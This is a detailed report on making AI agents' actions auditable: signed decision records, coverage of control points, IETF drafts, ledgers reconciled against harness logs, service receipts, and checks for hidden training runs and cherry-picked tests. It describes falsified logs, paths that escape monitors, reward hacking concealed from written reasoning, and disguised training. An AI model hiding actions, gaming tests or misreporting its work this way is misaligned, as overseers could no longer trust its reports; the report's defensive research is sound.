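Most logs record actions, so they have no entry for an action that was refused or never happened. Bradley B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, proposes recording decisions instead and protecting refusals as carefully as permissions. Refusals are useful to an auditor even when nothing went wrong, because a log with ten thousand permissions and no refusals may come from a well-behaved agent or from a check that never refuses anything.

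For a refusal to show that the action didn't happen, the service making the decision must also be able to block the action. If the service only advises, the agent may have gone ahead anyway.

B also wants an entry at the start of every state that someone may later need to reason about. Without a starting entry, an export that never finishes would leave no trace. If the record has a starting entry but no finishing entry, the operator is in effect claiming that the export is still running. That claim may be false, and a stalled export looks the same as a slow one.

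### Permission and execution

A record written beforehand describes what the agent asked to do, but something else may run. In an early version of Jing's system, the approval covered a description of the action but not the file that would carry it out, so someone could swap the file after approval. In a test of seven such swaps, two deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to a hash of the exact bytes to be run, and none of the seven executed. Approvals also had to be single-use, because an agent could otherwise present an old one again.

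The timing of the record needs evidence too. Sharif's format has a field for whether the writer made the record before, during or after the action. A dishonest writer can label a late record as an early one, and readers can't detect this from the field alone.

B describes a way to establish the order of a decision and the resulting action without trusting anyone's clock. When the decision service permits the refund agent's e-mail, it creates an unpredictable code. The mail gateway delivers the message only if it receives that code, and includes the code in its own record. The delivery can't have come before the decision, because the code didn't exist until then. The code must work only once and must expire, or an old decision could justify any number of later e-mails. Matching records alone would show that the records agree on what happened, but not which event came first.

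The code proves that the decision came first, but the service could still have recorded it later. To prevent that, the service has to withhold the code until it has committed the record, as Oathpost does with its answers.

Sharif requires two records whenever a high-risk system takes an action that changes something outside itself, one for the permission and one for the result. If the record of the result is missing, an auditor at least knows which action to ask about.

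### Actions that never reach the recorder

The upload in the example left no entry because it never reached the decision service. *Coverage* is the share of in-scope actions that pass through the recording point. Every guarantee so far depends on 100% coverage.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect and work out which ones a control can check from different positions. A control produces no decision record for an action it doesn't check.

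| Position of the control | Paths checked | Paths that depend on the set-up | Paths blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gateway for remote and local tools, with other network traffic blocked | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| The kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the paths escape every control above the kernel, so adding a second such control doesn't close any of them. For instance, a tool inside the harness can write a file directly, a program can keep working after the call that started it has ended, and an agent can schedule a job through the operating system to run at midnight. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified sit above the kernel, and only one enforces its rules inside the kernel.

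The study also measured coverage by replaying 15 fixed actions while a separate sensor recorded what the kernel did. With permission checks in the harness and a gateway in front of the tools, the controls checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, such as writing files, starting programs and opening network connections, took effect unchecked.

ActPlane, the control inside the kernel, had almost the opposite result. It checked none of the seven tool calls but seven of the eight other actions, missing one network message. It could have monitored more from inside the kernel, but it covers only certain operations. By these counts, the two arrangements together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together. A firewall that blocks direct connections, which worked in another of their tests, could have stopped the remaining message.

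The measured shares don't carry over to a working agent, because no model chose the actions, which covered only four of the 15 paths. The results for the other 11 come from analysis. The list of paths came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, so it may lack a path that nobody thought of. Kernel records also contain little meaning. They can show that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or customer request led to it.

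These paths are a problem for *HANSARD*, which describes its five recording points as places an agent can't bypass and still act. A program that keeps running after its tool call has ended is a counterexample, because the recorder captures the call that started it but not what it does later. Elsewhere, however, *HANSARD* guarantees completeness only on the channels it monitors.

It also requires the operator to make that limit public. Before the agent starts work, the operator signs and publishes a *readiness profile*, which lists which channels it monitors and which it knows it doesn't. Suppose the refund agent's profile lists web uploads as unmonitored. An investigator who finds no record of an upload then knows that nobody had arranged to collect one. If the profile lists uploads as monitored and another source shows that an upload took place, the operator has to explain the missing entry.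 The profile can't list a channel the operator doesn't know about, but it stops the operator from narrowing the scope after an incident.

### Drafts at the IETF

No Internet standard yet requires agents to record before acting. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a meeting to set up a working group on agent auditing. The group would have defined a common format for audit records and a way to pass identifying information between services, so that readers could link records from different organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. In late November, *No Decision Without a Record* described the effort as not yet a working group.

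Work on individual drafts has continued, though each expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their architecture in September, but it wouldn't impose the rule even if the IETF adopted it. The architecture is meant to prove afterwards what happened, and its scope excludes using records to control a running agent.

Sharif's draft comes closest to the rule. The August revision requires high-risk systems to write a record before they change external data, move money or delegate to another agent. It defines high-risk systems by reference to the EU AI Act. A July amendment postponed the Act's logging duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The draft also prefers a recorder separate from the agent, on the grounds that a separate recorder has no incentive to omit anything, but this is doubtful when the same operator runs both.

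According to *No Decision Without a Record*, the draft had reached revision 11 by November, which adds signed completeness statements. Like the signed total in the March case, such a statement is a definite claim that others can try to disprove.

Other drafts disagree about what should happen when recording fails. Gruszka's draft requires the system to mark an approval as used, in durable storage, before it releases the permission. But Liu and Ni's says that components that only observe should generally fail open, meaning that a recording failure doesn't stop the agent from acting. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) builds on an IETF framework for logging signed statements. It gives the log to an independent custodian, which would check that each sequence of records is complete. That version of the draft was due to expire in October.

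K. Zhang's October draft, *What an Agent Audit Record Can and Cannot Establish*, discusses the limit of all these formats. Zhang writes that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

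## Comparing an agent's record with one it did not write

Zhao proved that an auditor can't support a claim of compliance without an independent record. Dai and colleagues built a second record for coding agents and measured how many omissions it reveals. They also measured how many omissions people and language models notice when given only the harness's log.

### What harnesses leave out

Dai and colleagues audited the sixteen frameworks by having Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, read each one's source code three times and quote a file and line for every verdict. A DeepSeek model repeated the audit and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. Human judges sided with Claude on the other. Fourteen frameworks either keep no lasting session record or keep one that they rewrite or delete in normal use, while the other two only add to theirs. The audit excluded products without public source code,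 such as Claude Code.

Any of these frameworks could easily add a hash chain, so the researchers tested what that would achieve. They added one to the log kept by aider, a coding assistant, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, saying that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

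SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted tool calls from its logs even when no one had interfered with it. It accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. The saved log contains neither the reply nor the rejection. SWE-agent also rejects calls with invalid arguments. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made.

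These logs don't show what the model tried to do in the rejected calls. The calls never ran, so they had no effect on the outside world, but an investigator would want to know if one of them was an attempt to delete a database. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### How often readers notice

For the main test of readers, the researchers copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy. They removed a passage, rewrote one, or added one about something that never happened. Readers saw one copy at a time and had to say whether someone had altered it.

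| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Omissions noticed | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 35% | 10% |

Gemini detected most of the changes but also flagged two in five unaltered logs. DeepSeek flagged logs with omissions about as often as unaltered ones, so its verdict was nearly useless for finding omissions.

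The researchers revised their alteration script five times, fixing giveaways such as token counts that still included a deleted message. Over these revisions, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 picked out the altered copy with both copies side by side fell from 83.7% to 57.5%. Readers would probably notice less careful deletions more often.

If a harness never writes an entry, there is no deletion to hide. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 logs that were missing a reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 logs missing a reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models did much better with the invented sentence, which Claude flagged in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11.

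With the log, the same models identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. But they labelled too many of their citations as supported by something other than the agent's own words, overstating the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. A fluent and correct diagnosis can therefore make a log look better supported than it is.

Stronger models were available by late 2026 and might notice more of the forgeries, though Zhao's lemma about identical records applies to them too.

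### A ledger at two boundaries

Whatever a harness writes in its log, it has to call the model and act on the computer around it. Dai and colleagues recorded both, in a ledger outside the harness:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and every reply.
2. Another program logs each process that starts, its exit code (the number a program returns to indicate success or failure) and each file that changes.
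3. The ledger links its rows in a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
4. A small program copies the harness's log as it grows, so later edits to the log are visible.
5. After the run, a script splits the log into units. A unit is a piece of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output.
6. One check looks in the log for each unit from the ledger. A unit with no match is an omission.
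7. Another check looks in the ledger for each unit from the log. A unit with no match is a fabrication or a rewrite.

This two-way matching is called *reconciliation*. Suppose the refund agent ran behind such a proxy, and that its harness both left out the e-mail and invented a safety check:

| Event | In the harness's log | In the ledger | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up refund balance | Yes | Yes | Match |
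| Save draft reply | Yes | Yes | Match |
| E-mail the file to an outside address | No | Yes | Omission |
| Check the recipient against an approved list | Yes | No | Fabrication |

The ledger has the e-mail because the model's request to send it passed through the proxy.

Each log format needs its own rule of 15 to 26 lines of code for splitting a log into units. Some formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes. The rest of the mechanism takes about 230 lines.

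A dishonest harness could exploit two weaknesses in the check for omissions. The check accepts a match anywhere in the log, so if an agent sent the same e-mail twice, the harness could log it once without the check detecting the omission. In the first set of tests, the check missed 14 changes to text that the ledger held, 12 of them because a duplicate of the text survived in the log. The check also skips units shorter than 20 characters, which can include a command that deletes an entire directory. The ledger would still record the process that the command started, but this check doesn't compare processes with the log.

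### Why a model with both records can still miss the gap

A simpler method would be to give both records to a language model and ask what is missing. When Dai and colleagues gave their readers the ledger along with the log, the readers named the fault no more often than with the log alone. Those readers weren't asked to look for alterations, but a study of medical notes tested something close to this.

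Many doctors use AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. The usual check is a *judge*, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and looks for errors. The transcript gives the judge an independent record of what the note should contain. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was complete and correct, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered.

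They tested eight versions of a judge and counted how often it rated the flawed note below the matching correct note. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. When given a single note, as in real use, none of the eight flagged omissions at a useful rate without also flagging many correct notes. All eight ran on a GPT-family model without extended reasoning. A Gemini-family model did somewhat better with one of the eight versions, detecting about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, though it had some reasoning enabled.

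Fox and colleagues argue that this happens because the question "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check. They instead have it list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. A method that did this in several steps detected 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. A single-prompt method detected 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both were less reliable when the omitted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, much as duplicates in agent logs prevent the check from finding omissions.

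Reconciliation uses the same approach but is easier, because agent logs mostly copy text from the model and its tools, and a script can match that text exactly. A scribe paraphrases what the patient said, so a judge has to decide whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing.

### Results on logs the rules had never met

Dai and colleagues wrote their first matching rules on one set of logs and then tested the method on others:

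| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered logs flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Logs used to write the rules, with the originals for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| New logs from runs with a DeepSeek model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
| New logs from runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

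In the two main tests on new logs, the checks found 72 of 74 omissions. The false-alarm rate of 1 in 115 is too optimistic, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those logs. The GPT-5.5 test doesn't have this problem, because the researchers committed every rule before its first run. To test whether the rules were too lenient, they matched 199 unaltered logs against ledgers from other runs, and the check flagged every one.

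In the GPT-5.5 test, the search for false entries reported none in the 84 logs, but the search for omissions reported missing tool calls in 15 of them. Those reports were correct because SWE-agent had dropped the calls, although nobody had altered the logs.

Most of the 37 early false alarms occurred because the harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. Exempting that output removes these false alarms, but it also lets a harness rewrite the output, and only the exit code could then reveal the change.

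The tests covered five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. An agent that runs for weeks and handles customers' emails would produce more varied logs, and probably more cases the rules weren't written to handle.

### Attempts to defeat the ledger

The researchers also gave a model the matching rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to get a false entry past the check. It made 50 attempts in each of two rounds. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. A one-line change, which lets each sentence in the ledger match only one sentence in the log, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness. The researchers did not ask the model to hide an action, so the test shows little about how well the check for omissions would work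 against a harness that deliberately hides actions.

A harness can also give the model false test results. In 14 runs, the researchers set the harness to change any failing test's output to a passing one before the model or the log received it. The false output then passed through the proxy into the ledger, so the log and the model traffic agreed. But the ledger also recorded the exit code from the test itself, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

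The ledger works only if the harness can't write to it or bypass it. In the early runs, the harness could have inserted rows because it inherited the ledger's login details, though none of the five did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers separated the accounts and blocked every network route except the proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A refund agent would need at least one more route, to send e-mail, and every extra route needs its own recorder.

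The bigger assumption is that the operator is honest. The ledger is independent of the harness, so it would reveal a bug that dropped the refund agent's e-mail. But the operator runs both, and could edit the ledger too if it wanted to hide the e-mail. If the model provider keeps its own copies of the model calls, they can help detect such edits. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte.

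They fetched the provider's copy of each call by its identifier, which is enough to show that the calls in the ledger are genuine. But an operator that had deleted a call could withhold its identifier, so an auditor looking for deletions would need the provider's list of every call on the account. The provider's copies also contain only model traffic, not what happened on the operator's computers. If a company runs its own agent on its own model, it is also the provider, so this check involves no independent party.

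### Receipts from the services that agents call

In Sello, the protocol Figuera proposes in *Notarized Agents*, the second record comes from the services an agent calls, each of which signs a receipt for the call. The owner, meaning the person or company the agent acts for, can collect these receipts without relying on the agent's operator.

A call works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorization token containing the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
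2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. A refusal gets a receipt too.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log.

The owner finds the receipts by hashing the token and searching the logs for that hash, then checks each receipt's inclusion proof and signature and decrypts it. A receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, the software took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 milliseconds to check it, not counting the time to reach a public log.

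Figuera suggests comparing the receipts with the agent's own log. A receipt with no matching log entry points to an omission. If a log entry has no matching receipt, the agent may have invented the entry, or the service may have failed to issue a receipt.

The second finding is even weaker if services follow Figuera's suggestion to answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. The agent then doesn't have to wait for the log, but this abandons the commit-first rule that Oathpost follows. If the service crashes between answering and submitting, an action can take place without leaving a receipt.

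The owner can also miss real actions because of how Sello handles duplicates. To stop a service from presenting an old event as new, the owner treats receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, action, input, output and time to the nearest second. Two identical refunds in the same second would count as one.

### Services that issue no receipts

Figuera acknowledges that no service had adopted Sello and that none had a reason to. Figuera suggests three ways this could change. A law could require receipts, payment systems could settle only transactions that have them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. Making settlement depend on receipts looks the most promising, because a missing receipt would cost the service money at once. Browsers refuse unlogged certificates in a similar way. But this approach would cover only paid calls, and most of what an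 agent does with a customer's file isn't a purchase.

If only some services issue receipts, an operator can route sensitive actions through the others. The owner would still see receipts from the participating services, but no sign of the sensitive actions. A published list of participating services would help the owner tell which actions should have left a receipt.

Receipts also depend on the token. An operator could let the agent call a service with another credential, such as the company's ordinary password for that service. The owner would then have no token to hash, so it would find nothing.

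A service can also collude with the operator by withholding a receipt or signing a false one. Figuera's defence is to use many independent services, which assumes that at least one of those involved in an action is honest. An action that involves a bank, a shop and a delivery company should leave three receipts, so finding only one would be suspicious. The refund agent's e-mail involved only the company's own mail gateway, so no other service had a receipt.

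Many actions involve no outside service and so produce no receipts. For example, an agent can read a confidential file, delete a backup or copy a database within the operator's systems. The process and file records in Dai and colleagues' ledger cover some of these actions, but the operator controls those records. A second writer for these actions has to be inside the operator's premises without belonging to the operator, and few companies would welcome that.

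Figuera sketches a partial remedy called a *heartbeat*. Certain services would issue a receipt every few seconds whether or not the agent had called them, so a gap would suggest that someone was blocking the receipts. The operator could block heartbeats as well, so Figuera would also send some directly to the owner. Even a perfect heartbeat shows only that the channel is open, so an agent could delete the backup while heartbeats arrived on time.

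### What a second record exposes

A ledger of model traffic contains everything the model reads. For the refund agent, that includes the customer's entire file, so a record meant to protect the customer also creates another copy that someone could steal or misuse. In the later tests by Dai and colleagues, the ledger needed to be at least 1.08 times the size of the logs it was used to check. The stored ledger was 2.78 times their size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version.

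Storing only hashes of the units could reduce the exposure, since most of the matching relies on exact text. Dai and colleagues didn't test this. An auditor would still learn that something was missing, but not what it was.

Sello uses hashes inside its encrypted receipts, but the public part of each receipt contains the signing service's key identifier and the hash of the agent's token. Anyone can therefore count how often the holder of a token used a given service, without knowing who the holder is. Anyone who obtains the token can find all of its receipts. If the owner loses the decryption key, nobody can read the old receipts.

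Encryption also determines who can use the evidence. The refund agent acts for the company, so the company is the owner and the customer can't read the receipts. Figuera suggests also encrypting receipts for a regulator, who could then open them without the owner's cooperation. That would suit the customer better, but Figuera hasn't built it.

### The agent's own written account

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use this text to look for misbehaviour. The reasoning is a separate record from the harness's log, and it can leave out the main reason for an action even when the harness logs every word of it. The proxy can't fix this, because it records only what the model wrote.

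Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can cause such omissions. Its example involves *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't intend, such as making a test pass without fixing the fault. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

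*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reproduces the results, which come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

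Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. This evidence comes from one small run, and the effect may differ in larger models. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

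A model's reasoning can also be misleading when developers have not penalised its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on openly available models trained with a KL penalty, a common technique that discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. These models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

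Google could measure the unmentioned shortcuts because the solutions provided a second record. An auditor can do the same with an agent by listing its actions from a source other than its reasoning and checking whether the reasoning accounts for each one. This works for a shortcut visible in the code but less well for a motive, since an agent that e-mails a file to the wrong address by mistake can leave the same delivery record as one that does so deliberately.

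## Finding training runs and tests that a developer left out

The refund agent had to use other systems to do anything, so an auditor can look for its e-mail in the mail gateway's log. But a developer that trains and tests a model on its own computers may not need anyone else's system, and it usually holds every copy of the training logs and test results. Outsiders have no list of its safety tests, abandoned training runs or the incidents that no law requires it to report.

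Several other records could serve as such a list, each with its own gaps:

| List | Who writes it | How a run or test can stay off it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of planned tests | The developer, with an outside body that fixes the date | The developer tries the test privately and registers it only if the result is good |
| Job-scheduler records | Software on the computing cluster, which the developer may run itself | The developer uses another cluster, or deletes or mislabels the job |
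| Cloud bills | The cloud company | The developer uses its own chips, or the bill shows hours but not their purpose |
| Chip inventory | Chip makers and sellers, or a public registry | An intermediary buys the chips, or the cluster is too small to register |
| Energy records | The electricity company, or an inspector with a meter | The site generates its own power or shares a factory's meter |
| Evaluator's count | The organisation that runs the test | The developer tests in-house, or the evaluator keeps the count private |

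### Ten true scores, one published

If a buyer will accept a model that gives harmful answers to no more than five of 100 random dangerous prompts, a model that gives harmful answers to 10% of such prompts will pass a single test about 6% of the time.

If the developer repeats the test ten times with new prompts, the chance that at least one run has five or fewer failures is 1 − 0.942^10, or about 45%. With 27 runs it is about 80%. The developer can then publish the lucky run and omit the others. The published score is true, and a hash chain around it would pass verification, but the buyer will think the model is about twice as safe as it is.

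A buyer who knew there had been 27 runs could allow for luck even without seeing the other 26 scores, so most of the deception comes from hiding the number of runs.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks language models. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model there and publish only the best one's score.

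The researchers collected about 5,800 of these comparisons between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models had another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43. They found no private variants from academic labs. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider". Several of the researchers, including Singh, work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

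The researchers entered one model twice under different names to see how much a company could gain from multiple entries. It scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between its two entries. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The paper's simulations are less helpful because it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

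Arena disputed the size of the effect, saying the simulation's result depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that a company gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

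Arena also correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical entries overlap, but choosing the best of many scores favours those that this error has inflated. The published margins imply a standard error of roughly ten points per score, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes after release are a good way to remove this part of the gain, because they don't depend on which variant scored high by chance earlier.

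Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of picking the variant that Arena's voters like best. Arena regards that advantage as a real improvement, and it is one on Arena's own leaderboard, but it may not make the model better at anything else. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that an experimental Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

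Arena has since changed some of its rules. It first promised that if a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Its policy as of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), applies a similar mark to any score based on votes from before the release, however many variants the company tested. To have a score listed before the official release, a company must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

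Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score permanently and capping the number of private variants, for instance at three at a time. Under the April policy, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but a company can still withdraw an unreleased variant, and Arena sends the results to the company privately. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these provisions. Arena knows how many variants each company has tried, and it could print that number beside the published score without revealing the other scores.

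### Registering a test before it starts

Readers can also learn the number of tests if developers have to announce each one in advance, a practice scientists call pre-registration. For example, *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a study of language models used as accountability checks, has a public, timestamped plan that predates the collection of its main data. Readers can compare the plan with the results and ask about anything missing. But if registration is voluntary, developers can leave tests out of the register.

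*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter scheme for AI agents that do research. It tests whether an agent's result depended on the experiments it ran. Fresh agents get the same starting information but not the experimental results, and try to reach the same score. If none of them does, the original result probably depended on the experiments.

Someone claiming a discovery would gain by leaving out the attempts that succeeded. In two of the audits, none of 96 fresh agents reached the score. With 99% confidence, this puts an agent's chance of success below 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 4.7%. This bound is valid only if those 96 were all the attempts, and it would not be if the claimant had run 100 and left out four successes.

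The protocol has three defences against this:

- Before the run, the claimant registers the task, the model, the budget, the number of attempts and the rules for stopping and for analysing the results.
- Every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error budget, even if nobody finishes it. A claimant who is allowed a 5% chance of error overall and wants ten audits might get 0.5% for each, so extra tries no longer make a lucky pass more likely.
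- An independent authority anchors the records before the run, and the company that provides the model supplies records of its own. If the provider's records show 101 sessions and the claimant's ledger has 100, a start is missing.

Nobody has yet tested the third defence against a dishonest claimant. Ning and colleagues collected and checked all the records themselves, and no independent authority has issued a formal certificate. The provider's records also help only if the claimant uses that provider for every attempt. A claimant running a downloadable model on private hardware could rehearse as often as it liked and register once it was confident.

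Rehearsing is less useful if the authority keeps the final test secret, as the protocol requires. The claimant can then get a score only from the authority, so the authority's count of attempts at that test is complete. The same method would work for safety tests, although a developer could still practise on its own imitation of the secret test, and the evaluator would have no record of those attempts.

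### Matching a register with the cluster's records

Training runs and large tests leave traces in the software that assigns work to a cluster's chips. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), a paper on predicting microscope images, gives an example of a careful count. Its appendix lists all 309 training attempts in the project's tracking software, including restarted and abandoned ones. They used 17,506 accelerator-hours (one accelerator-hour is one chip working for one hour). About a tenth of that went to crashed and failed runs, which a report on successful runs alone would have left out.

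The researchers checked the tracking software against the records of SLURM, the cluster's job scheduler, and found runs that had stopped early. SLURM also listed 839 prediction jobs, which used another 5,585 hours. They give the total of 23,091 hours as a minimum because they couldn't always tell from a job's name what it was for. These researchers wanted a full count, but a developer with something to hide could give its jobs uninformative names on purpose. If it runs the cluster, it can also edit the scheduler's records.

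A computer can match two complete lists in seconds. Sampling becomes necessary when each check takes work, for instance when an auditor has to read code and question staff to find out whether a job should have been in the register. Suppose the scheduler lists 10,000 jobs, M of which are wrongly missing from the register, and the auditor checks n of the 10,000 at random. The chance of finding at least one missing job is approximately

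`1 − (1 − n/10,000)^M`

| Jobs missing from the register | Auditor checks 300 | Auditor checks 1,000 | Auditor checks 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 97% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |

As in any test for completeness, the auditor has to draw the sample from the scheduler's list, not from the register. If all 300 jobs in a sample appear in the register, that supports the claim that fewer than about 1% of jobs are missing. A sample of that size is of little use for finding a single dangerous training run, because the auditor would have to check 9,500 of 10,000 jobs for a 95% chance of finding it.

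Sampling chip-hours instead of jobs makes a large run much easier to find. The auditor picks a random chip and a random hour and asks what the chip was doing then. If a hidden run used 1% of the cluster's chip-hours, 300 such checks have a 95% chance of hitting it, even if it was only one of 10,000 jobs. The checks would still almost certainly miss a small job, such as a safety test that ran on one chip for an afternoon.

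### Making the chip-hours add up

A developer may want to prove that it did not train a model above some size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how it could do this through *compute accounting*. The developer lets a verifier check everything it ran and shows that the computation used adds up to the full capacity of its data centres. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verified jobs account for 7.1 million, a hidden run can have used at most 100,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running about 139 chips for the full 30 days.

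The total has to come from a reliable source. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests putting meters on the chips to count clock cycles or similar signs of activity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the data centre's operator keeps a register of jobs, and inspectors re-run some of them in a data centre that both sides trust. They do this because a dishonest operator could hide a training run by overstating how long its permitted jobs took. The operator could also report busy chips as idle.

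An outside sensor can check whether chips are idle. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. In the paper's scenario, the operator declares that the chip only answers prompts or idles. A program learns the current patterns of those activities and raises an alarm when the current doesn't match them, so the inspector doesn't need to anticipate how the operator might cheat.

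Kimpson then alternated short bursts of training with the declared work. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work that it learns from. Kimpson used a separate set of 340 five-second windows of this work to decide how unusual the current had to be before the monitor flagged it. Adding 18 windows of training to that set raised the threshold enough to hide one form of disguised training completely, and the monitor raised no alarm on declared work. It still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with that would have thought it was working. Inspectors therefore need to control what the chip does while they make the recording. The experiment used a single chip and a small model, and the operator didn't adapt its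 disguises to the monitor.

One meter for a whole data centre would be simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether this could detect training, using simulated power data. Chips that train a model together repeat the same cycle of work, which produces a rhythm in the power draw. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs. They also tested eight disguises. The most effective one varied the amount of work per cycle and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model with this disguise.

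Both methods test for training when the operator has declared some other activity. Catching an operator that declares one training run and carries out another would take a different check.

### Data missing from a declared run

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes *proof-of-training-data*, a way for a developer to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The developer hands over a transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the training code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier can then repeat the training between two saved copies and check whether the result is roughly the same.

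Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Choi and colleagues developed a test that takes less. It relies on the fact that a model briefly predicts the data it was just trained on better than other text. If a saved copy of the model shows no such improvement on the data supposedly used just before it was saved, the developer probably didn't train on that data. This test and a check on the data order together take about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The test can detect a developer that claims to have used data it left out of training, such as examples meant to make the model safer.

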